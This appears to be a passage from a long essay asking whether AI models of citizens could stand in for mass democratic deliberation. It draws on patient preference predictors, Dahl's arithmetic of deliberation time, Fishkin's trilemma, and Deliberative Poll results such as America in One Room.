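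Brennan observes, without citing data, that many students in introductory political philosophy courses, including the large ones Christiano used to teach, can't grasp the basic issues even with their grades at stake. But a student who can't explain a theory of justice in an exam may still know what they think is fair, just as someone who fails a quiz on the Senate may still vote sensibly. Brennan's point about incentives is better. If one vote almost never matters, voters have as little reason to examine their values as to study the facts, so Downs's inequality applies to both.

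### Competence and standing

These objections all concern people's competence, or how likely they are to judge well, rather than their standing, or whether the judgment is theirs to make. A decorator might choose better curtains than a homeowner would, but the homeowner still has the right to choose.

In medicine, knowing the facts is fairly clearly separate from having a say over values. A cancer patient who knows no pharmacology still decides whether to have chemotherapy. The doctor explains how often the drugs work and what the side effects are like, and the patient decides whether the chance of a longer life is worth months of nausea. If the patient doesn't understand, the doctor should explain again, but doesn't gain the authority to choose for them.

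Someone else normally makes an adult patient's treatment decisions only when the patient no longer can, for instance because of a severe stroke or dementia. In many countries this surrogate, often a close relative, should follow a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides that standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided if able and the moral claim that the answer should settle the treatment. Modeled participation depends on the same two parts.

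A patient's standing to decide depends on a minimum of competence, because they must be able to understand the options and choose between them. Most people who would fail a pharmacology exam easily meet this requirement.

Competence matters more in voting than in medical decisions, because a patient who chooses badly mostly harms themselves, while voters who choose badly also harm other people. Under the sample proposal, those people include some who will never have a vote. Some philosophers conclude that knowledgeable people should have more power, though David Estlund rejects that inference. The conclusion would do little to support citizen models, because a citizen model is supposed to count the uninformed person's own values, not replace them with a better judge's.

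### How accurately other people and machines predict

Substituted judgment is harder because most patients don't leave clear instructions, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that existing instructions often fail to cover the situation that arises. Surrogates have to guess, and researchers have tested their guesses by giving patients and surrogates the same hypothetical scenarios. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, and found that surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them as surrogate or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

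Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates know what individual patients want. If 70% of patients wanted treatment in some set of scenarios, a surrogate who always answered "treat" would be right 70% of the time while knowing nothing about the individual.

In 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed using statistics instead, through a patient preference predictor. It would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and estimate what a particular patient would want from how answers vary with age, religion, education and similar traits. Starke and colleagues' *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a machine-learning version, built with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model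 was trained on demographic data, another on the kind of information found in health records, and a third on richer data about personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is close to the surrogates' average in the older studies, and how good it is also depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation.

Some critics of the statistical predictor objected that it would decide a patient's treatment from facts about other people. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing a language model trained on material from the patient's own life, such as emails, health records and interviews. Their proposal closely resembles a citizen model, and it drew at least sixteen published responses. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, for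 example, argued that respecting a patient requires understanding the patient's reasons, and that a language model can't do this.

Earp and colleagues reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that it helps to know whether Grandpa would want treatment, even if nobody knows exactly why he would or wouldn't. They say the model could also offer reasons for relatives to check. In their example, the model cites a 1990 email in which a patient called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate.

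Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient has left relevant statements, such as an email, relatives should read the original words. They should also see the date and context, since a remark may have been a joke or made during a bad week. If the patient has left no such statements, she argues, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and still sound like the patient. She proposes a search tool that finds and quotes the patient's own statements. Her dilemma is perhaps too simple, because scattered evidence about someone's values might support a prediction that no single email does. It is a stronger objection to the sample proposal, since hardly anyone has written about who should own an asteroid.

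Earp and colleagues would use their predictor only for patients who have lost decision-making capacity, and in most cases alongside human surrogates. Surrogates also distinguish taking advice from giving up authority. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made.

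### Which patient the uninformed citizen resembles

An adult who knows nothing about asteroid mining is like a cancer patient who knows nothing about drugs. Someone can explain the facts to either of them and then ask what they want. Low quiz scores may show how much explaining is needed, but they don't make a person impossible to consult, as an unconscious patient is.

The comparison with the unconscious patient fits better in an emergency, when doctors may have to act before they can ask. A permanent rule about other stars doesn't seem that urgent. The comparison also fits some people who can't answer. A model might recover the earlier values of an adult with advanced dementia, but people not yet born have no earlier values, so somebody has to judge their interests directly, as parents and doctors do for a newborn.

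Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a predictor could draft instructions for future care while the patient is still competent to correct and approve them. This is closer to the citizen's situation, because a citizen can also check what a model produces. A citizen model could likewise draft a ballot for the citizen to correct and approve.

### Whether anyone is an expert on values

If some people were experts on ends, ignorance about ends would matter as well as ignorance about facts, and citizens might owe those experts the deference they owe pharmacologists. Christiano grants that some people think about values better than others, but he claims that a diverse society has no publicly acceptable standard for identifying them. People would dispute any official ranking, and those near the bottom would have good reason to think that their interests counted for less.

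In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman used versions of the trolley problem to test whether irrelevant details sway professional philosophers less than other people. In the "switch" case, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the "push" case, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar. Of the philosophers who read the push case first, 73% rated the two acts as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who read the switch case first.

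The order also affected whether the philosophers endorsed a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect. Of those who read the push case first, 46% endorsed it, compared with 62% of those who read the switch case first. Whether a majority endorsed the doctrine therefore depended on which case they read first.

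Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to resist order effects. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They also tested framing, by describing the same medical program either as saving 200 of 800 people or as letting 600 die. Order and framing swayed the philosophers as much as the other academics. The delay didn't reduce the effects, and neither did familiarity with the cases, a previously stable opinion or self-reported expertise on the issue. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, later work has confirmed the findings.

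The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood reply that one case may teach people something relevant to the next, so a changed answer needn't be a mistake. They add that perception shows order effects too, yet we still trust our eyes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that experts learned much from a boxcar story they had probably known for years. They think the important question is how large and common the effects are.

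Regina Rini, another philosopher, finds it odd that people familiar with these cases didn't repeat their usual answers. Perhaps the ones who shifted had never settled on an answer, which would be harmless unless they claimed that their intuitions were reliable. The 2015 study counts against this explanation, since people who reported stable opinions shifted as much as the rest. Rini isn't convinced, because professionals may be reluctant to call their opinions unstable.

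Philosophical training may still be useful despite these results. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite other research in which philosophers did unusually well at evaluating arguments and at solving simple math problems with tempting wrong answers. That is a good reason to ask a philosopher whether one's views are consistent, but not to let the philosopher choose one's goals. Fifteen seconds is also a very short time to reflect. Still, the results are a problem for anyone who wants a system to predict what citizens would conclude after reflection, because the system would have to choose the order in which each simulated citizen meets the arguments, and that order might determine the conclusion.

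### What remains if ignorance affects only means

If ignorance damages people's judgments about means but doesn't affect their ends, then the claim that people can't inform themselves supports a much smaller role for AI than the sample proposal gives it. A system could ask all adults how much weight they give to future people, whether work earns ownership, and how much inequality they would accept for a given gain. It could then use the best available forecasts to work out which rule fits each set of answers. If the forecast for the poorest were $2,000, Ana's vote would go to the first-use rule and Ben's to equal shares. Ana could check the forecast and reasoning and say whether she agreed, so nobody would have to guess her reflective verdict.

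Even this smaller role carries a good deal of power. Changing the forecast from $2,000 to $1,200 would change the votes of everyone who shares Ana's threshold, so citizens would want rival forecasts and people with a motive to challenge them. Someone also has to decide which facts a person needs to count as informed. Christiano warns that it is hard to measure how well people can inform themselves without making assumptions about their interests.

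The case for extrapolation is stronger when the question involves trade-offs. If people have no thresholds until they have thought about concrete cases, a questionnaire will collect hasty answers, and a model might better predict the answers they would give after thinking. But participants in the end-of-life study could revise their own answers after seeing a handful of scenarios. Whether predicting everyone else's answers is justified depends partly on how long it would take to show them the cases.

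## Calculating how long deliberation by everyone would take

The claim that billions of people cannot deliberate together is mostly about time, so we can check it with arithmetic. In *On Democracy* (1998), the political scientist Robert Dahl started with a committee of ten. If each member speaks for ten minutes, the meeting lasts an hour and forty minutes. At ten minutes each, 10,000 citizens would need more than 200 eight-hour days. The world's 8.2 billion people, speaking one after another day and night, would need about 156,000 years.

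Dahl knew this calculation is artificial. In real town meetings a few people do most of the talking, and the rest keep quiet because someone has already made their point, they have stage fright, or they don't much care. A lot of discussion also happens outside the meeting. But Dahl thought considerably fewer than 100 people could speak in any one meeting. The speakers in effect represent everyone else, and nothing guarantees that they are typical.

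Better technology doesn't remove the problem. Dahl pointed out in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (1984) that electronic communication can overcome distance but not the limits set by time. If all 8.2 billion people recorded their ten minutes at once, they would finish in ten minutes, but hearing every recording would still take one person 156,000 years.

### Small groups and layers of delegates

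Other designs are much faster. If everyone joins a group of ten, 820 million groups can meet at the same time and finish in 100 minutes. But each person hears only nine others. If 1% of people hold some view and groups are assigned at random, about 90% of the groups will contain nobody who holds it.

Delegates could carry arguments from one group to another. Each group would send one member to a second round, again in groups of ten, and so on until the tenth round, when the last eight people would meet. Ten rounds of 100 minutes would take about 17 hours. But nine in ten people would drop out after each round, so 99% of humanity would attend only one or two meetings and then wait for the outcome.

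The rounds can also distort opinion badly. Suppose that 40% of people want to hold space resources in trust for future generations and 60% don't. People join groups at random, and each group sends a delegate from its majority to the next round, with a coin toss to settle ties. Supporters of the trust would make up about 27% of the people in the second round, 6% in the third and 0.01% in the fourth. Choosing delegates by lot would avoid this bias, but the organizers could get a random sample faster by drawing a few hundred people at the start.

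Elected representatives also lack the time to hear from everyone. Dahl calculated that a member of the US House of Representatives who gave each adult in the district ten minutes would need more than 20 years of eight-hour days. At that rate, each member of a 1,000-member world parliament would need about 468 years to meet 8.2 million constituents. The usual solution is to govern in smaller units, where each person has more of a say. Dahl objects that small units can't deal with large problems, and setting a rule for the whole galaxy would be among the largest.

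### Two days for every adult

Hearing everyone is impossible, but it may be possible to give everyone time to study and discuss a question. If each of roughly 5.8 billion adults spent two eight-hour days on it, the total would be 93 billion person-hours, or 46 million working years of 2,000 hours each. The total is large only because there are so many people, each of whom would give up 16 hours.

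How much time deliberation would take up depends on how often people have to do it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports that in 2025 people in the United States averaged 0.28 hours a day on organizational, civic and religious activities combined, or about 102 hours a year. They averaged 5.16 hours a day on leisure and sports, or about 1,880 hours a year. Congress considers some 2,500 bills a year, according to a 2004 count in The New York Review of Books, and Hidalgo's figures for a later Congress were higher.

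| Questions a year | Hours per adult | Comparison with American averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | Three days of leisure |
| 6 | 96 | Nearly all organizational, civic and religious time |
| 100 | 1,600 | 85% of all leisure |
| 2,500 | 40,000 | Four and a half times the hours in a year |

So the lack of time is a very good argument against having everyone deliberate on every bill, but a poor one if they only have to deliberate on one permanent rule. This is a problem for the sample proposal, because modeled participation seemed most necessary for civilizational questions, and those should be rare if their answers are meant to last for thousands of years.

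Two days might not be enough. If people needed 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, deliberating would take up about a month of an American's leisure time, which still seems bearable once in a lifetime. It would be too much if they needed years of education, as Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred would.

Averages also hide differences in how much leisure people have. American men had about 300 more hours of it in 2025 than women did, and the figures don't cover poorer countries. People with more spare time would contribute more to a scheme that relied on it.

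### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a conflict among three democratic goals: political equality, deliberation and mass participation. Political equality means everyone's voice or vote counts the same. He argues that with familiar institutions, achieving any two of these goals usually means losing the third.

A national election combines equality with mass participation. Everyone can vote and each vote counts once, but most voters have little reason to think hard about the issues. A minipublic combines deliberation with equality, because everyone has the same chance of selection, but it leaves nearly everyone out. Open meetings and online forums can combine deliberation with wide participation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that these formats lose equality because access is uneven and organized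 interests can take over.

The three goals are logically compatible, since ten villagers can achieve all of them by talking for 100 minutes and then voting. Whether billions of people could do the same depends on what deliberation requires. In *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2003), the political theorist Robert Goodin describes the usual ideal as a free and equal exchange among everyone whom a decision affects. That is impossible for the whole world, because the exchange would take 156,000 years. If deliberation only requires each person to hear a fair range of reasons and answer them, then whether all three goals can be achieved depends on the resources available.

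### A national holiday for deliberation

Fishkin and the law professor Bruce Ackerman have estimated what deliberation by everyone might cost in the United States. Fishkin runs Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of a few hundred people spends a weekend discussing public policy. In The American Prospect, he and Ackerman proposed giving every American the same opportunity on a holiday called Deliberation Day, two weeks before each presidential election.

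People would watch a televised debate at a local school or community center, then split into groups of fifteen for an hour to decide which questions the candidates had left unanswered. Each group would take its questions to an assembly of 500, where local party representatives would respond. After lunch everyone would do it again. *Deliberation Day*, a book excerpt from the Center for American Progress, sets the pay at $150 and spreads the holiday over two days so that some people can work while others deliberate.

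In *Reviving Democratic Citizenship?*, Ackerman estimates that running the facilities would cost about $2 billion if 50 to 70 million people came. Paying them $150 each would add $7.5 billion to $10.5 billion. The biggest cost would be a lost day of economic output, which Ackerman would avoid by moving the Presidents' Day holiday from February to October. Paying every adult on Earth $150 a day for two days would cost about $1.7 trillion, or roughly 1.5% of the world's annual output, which is a large but not absurd amount to spend once on a permanent rule.

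Fishkin now thinks a society could overcome the trilemma, and sees no obstacle to Deliberation Day except a lack of political will. That seems a little too optimistic. About 140 million Americans voted in 2008, so even Ackerman's attendance figures imply that at least half of voters would stay home. If those absent were mostly night-shift workers and parents of small children, the discussion would miss much of what they know, and Fishkin accepts that those who came would no longer be a representative sample.

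Neighborhood meetings can also miss some views, because neighbors are not a random sample of the population. A random assembly of 500 has a more than 99% chance of including someone who holds a view shared by 1% of the population, but an assembly in Ohio would include few people who know what it is like to farm in Malawi. For a question about the whole world, organizers would have to mix people across countries, presumably online and with translation.

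Ackerman and Fishkin would limit each day to between two and four issues, and whoever chose the issues would have a good deal of power. Their book's reviewer in The New York Review of Books also worries that politicians would try to corrupt the process. California created ballot initiatives to give ordinary voters power over politicians and wealthy interests, but the reviewer thinks those groups have since captured the initiatives.

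### Deliberating in one's own head

Goodin would save time by having people do much of their deliberating in their own heads. Each citizen would weigh the reasons for and against a policy while imagining how it looks to the people it affects, rather than talking with everyone. Goodin calls this making others "imaginatively present". Everyone can do it at the same time, so it would take 8 billion people no longer than a small group.

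Some evidence suggests that private thought accounts for much of the change in people's views even when they meet to deliberate. Goodin and Niemeyer, in *Internal Reflection versus Public Discussion in Deliberative Democracy*, studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. But this was only one jury. If the information came first, as it usually does, jurors who were open to changing their minds may have done so before the discussion began. They may also have listened more carefully because they expected to discuss what they heard.

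People can imagine only a limited number of perspectives. According to Ralston (2010), in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*, Goodin relies on Herbert Simon's studies of attention to suggest that people can take in about five more perspectives at once by imagining them than by considering them one at a time. This is an improvement, but it still leaves out nearly everyone, and people may imagine strangers badly. Downs's problem also applies, because careful imagining takes effort. Goodin intends private reflection to supplement discussion, not replace it.

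### Spreading the discussion across many forums

Another response is to stop expecting any one forum to do everything. On what theorists call the systemic view, a minipublic can supply careful reflection, an election can supply equal votes, and journalists and protesters can raise complaints that both have missed. The result depends on how well these parts work together. Goodin and Dryzek's *Deliberative Impacts* lists several ways a minipublic can influence politics, such as informing public debate, testing how a proposal will be received, or occasionally making the policy itself.

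The essay *Why Millions Can Deliberate* cites ancient Athens as a precedent, where a council worked alongside a mass assembly and large citizen juries. Its author complains that admirers of the council tend to forget the assembly, and blames modern societies for treating democracy as something to do after work. This is a fair point about priorities, but Athens didn't solve the problem of numbers either. Dahl notes that the assembly could hold only a small fraction of the citizens, even after their number had fallen to perhaps 30,000 men.

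The best argument for the systemic view is that people don't need to hear every person to hear every argument. Dahl's silent townspeople often had nothing to add because someone else had already made their point. Two eight-hour days are long enough for 96 ten-minute arguments, and 8.2 billion people might not have many more than 96 distinct arguments about who should own an asteroid. An argument can also spread quickly, reaching the whole world in ten steps if everyone who hears it passes it on to ten new people.

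In practice, some arguments spread much more easily than others. An argument made by a poor community in a minor language may never reach the people who draw up the list of 96. It is also hard to tell when a deliberative system has failed, because its defenders can point to a thoughtful panel when an election is shallow, and to the election when the panel is ignored.

### Whether a model's vote is participation

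Modeled participation escapes the trilemma only on paper. Every adult's model gets one vote, and each vote is supposed to reflect careful thought, but the adults themselves do nothing, and some may not know that a decision is being made. Calling this mass participation would mean that everyone in a population participates when a pollster samples it.

The sample proposal doesn't involve deliberation either, since the system predicts each person's verdict separately. Its designers could have the models debate one another, but 5.8 billion models form about 17 quintillion possible pairs. At a billion conversations a second, it would take more than 500 years for every pair to talk. The designers would have to use small groups, delegates or summaries instead, with the same distortions as before.

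Modeled participation is therefore much closer to a minipublic than to an election. Like a minipublic, it tries to give everyone's considered views equal weight without asking everyone to take part, but in a minipublic some actual people consider the issues. Goodin dismisses even that as "ersatz deliberation", because nothing guarantees that a panel would reach the conclusion everyone would have reached together. The same objection applies at least as strongly to a set of predictions.

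King (2012), in *Economic theories of democratic legitimacy*, says that deliberative theories typically require that citizens at least have the opportunity to take part. The sample proposal could meet that condition if it let people deliberate and vote for themselves, and used models only for those who did not take part. But if turnout resembled Ackerman's forecast for Deliberation Day, the models would cast at least half the votes and could defeat a clear majority of the people who did.

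Prediction can also save time without replacing anyone's vote. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues discuss, drafts many statements of a group's common ground and predicts how each member would rank them. Members see only the most promising drafts, which they can criticize and vote on, so anyone whose views the system got wrong can object before the group settles on a statement.

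## Finding out what ordinary people do when given time and information

Two days of deliberation for every adult might be affordable once in a lifetime, but the time would be wasted if most people couldn't use it. Some critics of deliberative democracy think they couldn't, because, as King summarizes their view, deliberating well takes abilities that few people have. One of these critics, the judge Richard Posner, called the idea of the public making thoughtful decisions about policy a "pipe dream hardly worth the attention of a serious person", in a line quoted by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*

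If Downs is right, people know little about politics mostly because of their circumstances, and they should learn once somebody pays for their time and gives them the facts and a reason to care. If the limit is their ability, as Posner argues, free time won't help. We can test this by changing people's circumstances and seeing what they do.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll in 1988, and organizers had run about 160 of them by mid-2025, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025). Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

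1. A polling firm recruits a random sample, stratified so that it resembles the public.
2. Participants answer a questionnaire before they see any of the project's materials.
3. Organizers give them a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee with differing views has checked it for balance and accuracy.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in randomly assigned groups of about a dozen. The moderators' training teaches them to give no hint of their own views.
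5. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts who disagree with one another answers them in front of everyone.
6. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private. Nobody asks them to vote or reach a consensus.
7. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussion.

Fishkin told Zócalo Public Square's *This Poll Makes You Deliberate* that the method overcomes rational ignorance because each person has one voice in a group of 10 instead of one in millions. That is only part of the explanation. The organizers mainly reduce C, the cost of study in Downs's inequality, by paying participants and bringing the information to them. The benefit side barely changes, since these polls are usually only advisory. But participants also have to explain themselves to a dozen strangers. Fishkin and Siu cite the psychologist Ziva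 Kunda, who concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments.

### America in One Room

The best-documented case is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019. All but three stayed to the end. Participants considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and a control group of 844 answered the same questions.

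On 26 of the proposals the parties began far apart. At least 15% of each party had chosen opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 10, and most of their fellow partisans leaned the same way. Some of the largest shifts were on these proposals:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
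| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The control group changed very little. Among participants, the parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. But on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the gap grew from 4.6 points to 5.0. Participants also rated the other party more warmly on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

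Fishkin and colleagues also report that the people who started at 0 or 10 moderated on all 26 proposals. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay or move down, so even careless answers would produce some moderation. The comparison with the control group is more informative, and the effect is still present there.

The direction of these changes is encouraging, though a changed mind doesn't prove good reasoning. Many participants moved against their own party's position. Whatever the right policy is, Democrats who became less supportive of the economic proposals raised sensible concerns about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with different conditions.

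Participants also answered two knowledge questions that the weekend didn't cover, about which party controlled the House and which controlled the Senate. They did no better on these when they left Dallas than when they arrived. Ten months later they did significantly better, and the control group did not improve as much. Apparently the participants had learned the answers on their own after the event. Two questions are a weak test, but under Downs's theory hardly anyone would bother with this kind of learning.

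### Pennsylvania, and a forum in 32 countries

The organizers repeated the exercise in Philadelphia in June 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* reports that 175 registered voters spent a weekend discussing subjects including elections, immigration and housing. The share dissatisfied with American democracy fell from 75% before the event to 54% afterwards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *175 Pennsylvanians discussed controversial policies* (2025). Spotlight PA (2025) reports that Democrats' support for requiring voters to show photo ID obtained with proof of citizenship rose from less than half to 57%. Democrats were only part of a small sample, so that rise may reflect changes of mind by perhaps ten people. It still repeats the pattern from Dallas, with partisans moving toward a position associated with the other side.

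Both of these polls took place in one rich country, but the Meta Community Forum of 2022 is closer to a global assembly. Polling firms recruited participants in 32 countries, in 19 languages, and paid them to discuss harm, safety and governance in the virtual worlds that Meta and others were planning. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data from 6,342 people. The organizers randomly assigned people to online discussions or to a control group that only answered the surveys, which makes this a cleaner experiment than the one in Dallas.

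Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether people changed places with one another or all drifted together. They took pairs of participants and checked whether the one with the higher score before the event still had the higher score afterwards. Leaving ties aside, if S pairs kept the same order and R pairs reversed it, the measure, called Kendall's tau, is

τ = (S − R) / (S + R)

Suppose three people start at 2, 5 and 8. If they end at 4, 5 and 6, they have converged but kept their order, so τ is 1. If the first person moves to 6 and the others don't move, one of the three pairs has reversed and τ is 1/3. On 97% of the 71 questions, τ was lower among people who deliberated than in the control group. A citizen model that shifted everyone's current answer by the average amount would not reproduce this reshuffling, because it would keep everyone in the same order.

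Confused people would reshuffle their answers too, so a low τ can't show that anyone reasoned well. Goyal and colleagues provide better evidence. They had a language model code 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups at an American event in 2021. Groups that heard more support for a proposal moved further toward it, and the link was stronger when speakers backed up their positions with reasons or examples. Statements that merely added something new had no such effect. Nobody randomized what people heard, so this is only a correlation, but we would expect it if people were responding to reasons.

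The forum took place on a Stanford platform with no human moderator. Software manages the speaking queue, limits each turn to 45 seconds and nudges quiet people to speak. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, report more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025. They describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person, to use ordinary video chat with a human moderator, or to use the platform. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. The results of an audio-only trial in Nepal were mostly consistent with this.

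This makes deliberation in many countries look practical. However, a sample from 32 countries doesn't represent all of humanity, and Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that online meetings can exclude people who struggle with the technology or have no quiet place to talk.

### Briefing or discussion

The control groups in Dallas and in the Meta forum received neither the briefing nor the discussion, so comparing them with participants can't show which of the two mattered. To find out, researchers need another group that gets only the briefing. Fishkin and Siu cite two studies that separated the effects of the two, by Farrar and colleagues in 2010 and Sandefur and colleagues in 2020. They say that people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

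The jurors in Goodin and Niemeyer's study changed their views most while taking in information, but they knew a discussion was coming. Someone who receives only a booklet has about as much reason to study it as any other voter.

Written information can still teach people facts. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) analyzed survey experiments connected with 13 real minipublics, with more than 10,000 respondents. Information from the minipublics improved voters' policy knowledge fairly evenly across groups, though ethnic minorities and some income brackets gained slightly less. So a minipublic's summary may be enough to correct a factual mistake, but people seem to need a conversation, or at least to expect one, before they reconsider a policy.

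### How long the changes last

In Dallas, most of the changes in participants' policy views faded. Fishkin and Bolotnyy averaged each participant's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it had risen to 4.01. Compared with the control group, the long-term effect on policy views appears to have vanished.

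The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform is more encouraging. More than 500 people deliberated online about elections, and researchers surveyed them again about three months later. Support for restoring voting rights to people with felony convictions after prison rose from 50% to 65% after deliberation, then fell to 58% by the follow-up. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%. Support for auditing a random sample of ballots rose from 57% to 64% and stayed there. The lab's claim that the changes "largely persist" is generous, since about half of each of the two biggest shifts had disappeared, and three months is a much easier test than ten.

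Fishkin and Bolotnyy argue that in a public consultation it doesn't matter if changes of opinion fade. The purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh, before they forget them and go back to their usual news sources and friends. This is a fair defense of a poll that advises a legislature next month. It is a weaker defense of a permanent rule, because somebody has to decide whether the Sunday opinion or the one ten months later counts as the considered view. Forgetting a good argument shouldn't count against it, but participants may also have heard a good reply after they got home, and the surveys can't distinguish forgetting an argument from hearing a good reply to it.

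Changes in people's attitudes toward politics lasted better. In the democratic reform study, the share who thought their political opinions were worth listening to rose from 65% to 75% and was still 74% three months later. A year after Dallas, 91% of participants intended to vote, compared with 86% of the control group.

### Who accepts the invitation

Even when organizers draw names at random, the people invited choose whether to come. In the Dallas study, the share with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among participants than in the control group. Participants also started out 0.33 points more liberal on the policy score, a larger difference than the 0.27-point shift the weekend produced.

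The study's most striking result was that, just before the 2020 election, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 points, while the control group did so by only 4. Some of that gap must reflect who went to Dallas. Fishkin and colleagues tried to adjust for this by modeling the control group's votes from party, education, race, earlier opinions and other traits, then applying the model to the participants. It predicted most participants' votes well but underestimated support for Biden among people with middling policy scores. When they estimated the effect of the weekend's changes in policy views, they found that these raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points. That effect is believable and much smaller than the raw gap suggests.

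They also reply that participants didn't start out as unusually good citizens. At the start, the two groups did about equally well on five of seven general knowledge questions and were equally ready to believe that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. This helps their case, but both groups came from a standing panel of people who had agreed to answer surveys. Neither group included people who refuse all surveys, and a world vote would include a great many of them.

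Paying more might bring some of them in. WHYY's *Gov. Shapiro visits Philly to kick off 'deliberative polling' experiment* reports that organizers in Philadelphia covered travel and hotels and paid participants for their time. These expenses are one reason critics call the process costly.

### Who writes the briefing

Even a balanced briefing influences what people think about. Votebeat's *How would ordinary voters resolve Pennsylvania's big election policy debates?* (2025) describes a small group in Philadelphia discussing early voting. Their briefing listed better access as an advantage and cost as a drawback, and the group mostly decided that early voting was redundant because people could already vote by mail. Nobody considered that Pennsylvanians were using mail ballots as a makeshift form of early voting, requesting, completing and returning them in one visit to an elections office,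 and that this had caused long lines and confusion.

To guard against bias, Fishkin and colleagues rely on the advisory committee, competing experts and neutral fact-checkers who answer groups' questions. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) also cites research finding that elites can't easily manipulate minipublics through framing. These are good answers to a charge of bias, but they don't address the Philadelphia problem, which was an omission. A committee of opponents can easily leave out something neither side has thought of. The natural test would be to give similar panels different but balanced briefings and compare the results.

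Choosing the topic is also a kind of framing, and Meta collaborated on a forum about the kind of product it was developing. It also matters who evaluates the method. A writer in Democracy Journal describes deliberative polling as "more or less owned and operated" by Fishkin, who is a coauthor of both main papers on Dallas. This is a reason for some caution about the more generous interpretations, but not for dismissing the numbers, which come with control groups and public data.

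### Polarization and dominance

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicts that discussion will push groups toward extremes. If most members already lean one way, most of the arguments they hear will too, and members who want approval will adjust their views to match the rest. Fishkin and colleagues reply that their design weakens both mechanisms, because the briefing supplies arguments for each side, random assignment mixes the groups, and private questionnaires give members less reason to conform.

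The Dallas results support them, at least where the parties began far apart. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals. Broader research on deliberation is divided. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers in which about half of those that took a side found that deliberation increased polarization, and half found that it reduced it. In the Meta forum, disagreement grew on some questions and shrank on others, while people in the control group, who simply answered twice, tended to converge. More disagreement isn't necessarily a failure, since people who understand a question better may discover they want different things. Sunstein's worry does apply to groups of like-minded people, which is a good reason not to let participants choose their own groups.

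Educated people might also dominate the discussion. Time limits and nudges help even out speaking time, and earlier work on the Stanford platform found that speaking turns were about as equal as in person. Influence is harder to equalize, because in the 2021 transcripts even participants who said nothing about a topic moved toward the views they heard. A few persuasive speakers could therefore sway a quiet group.

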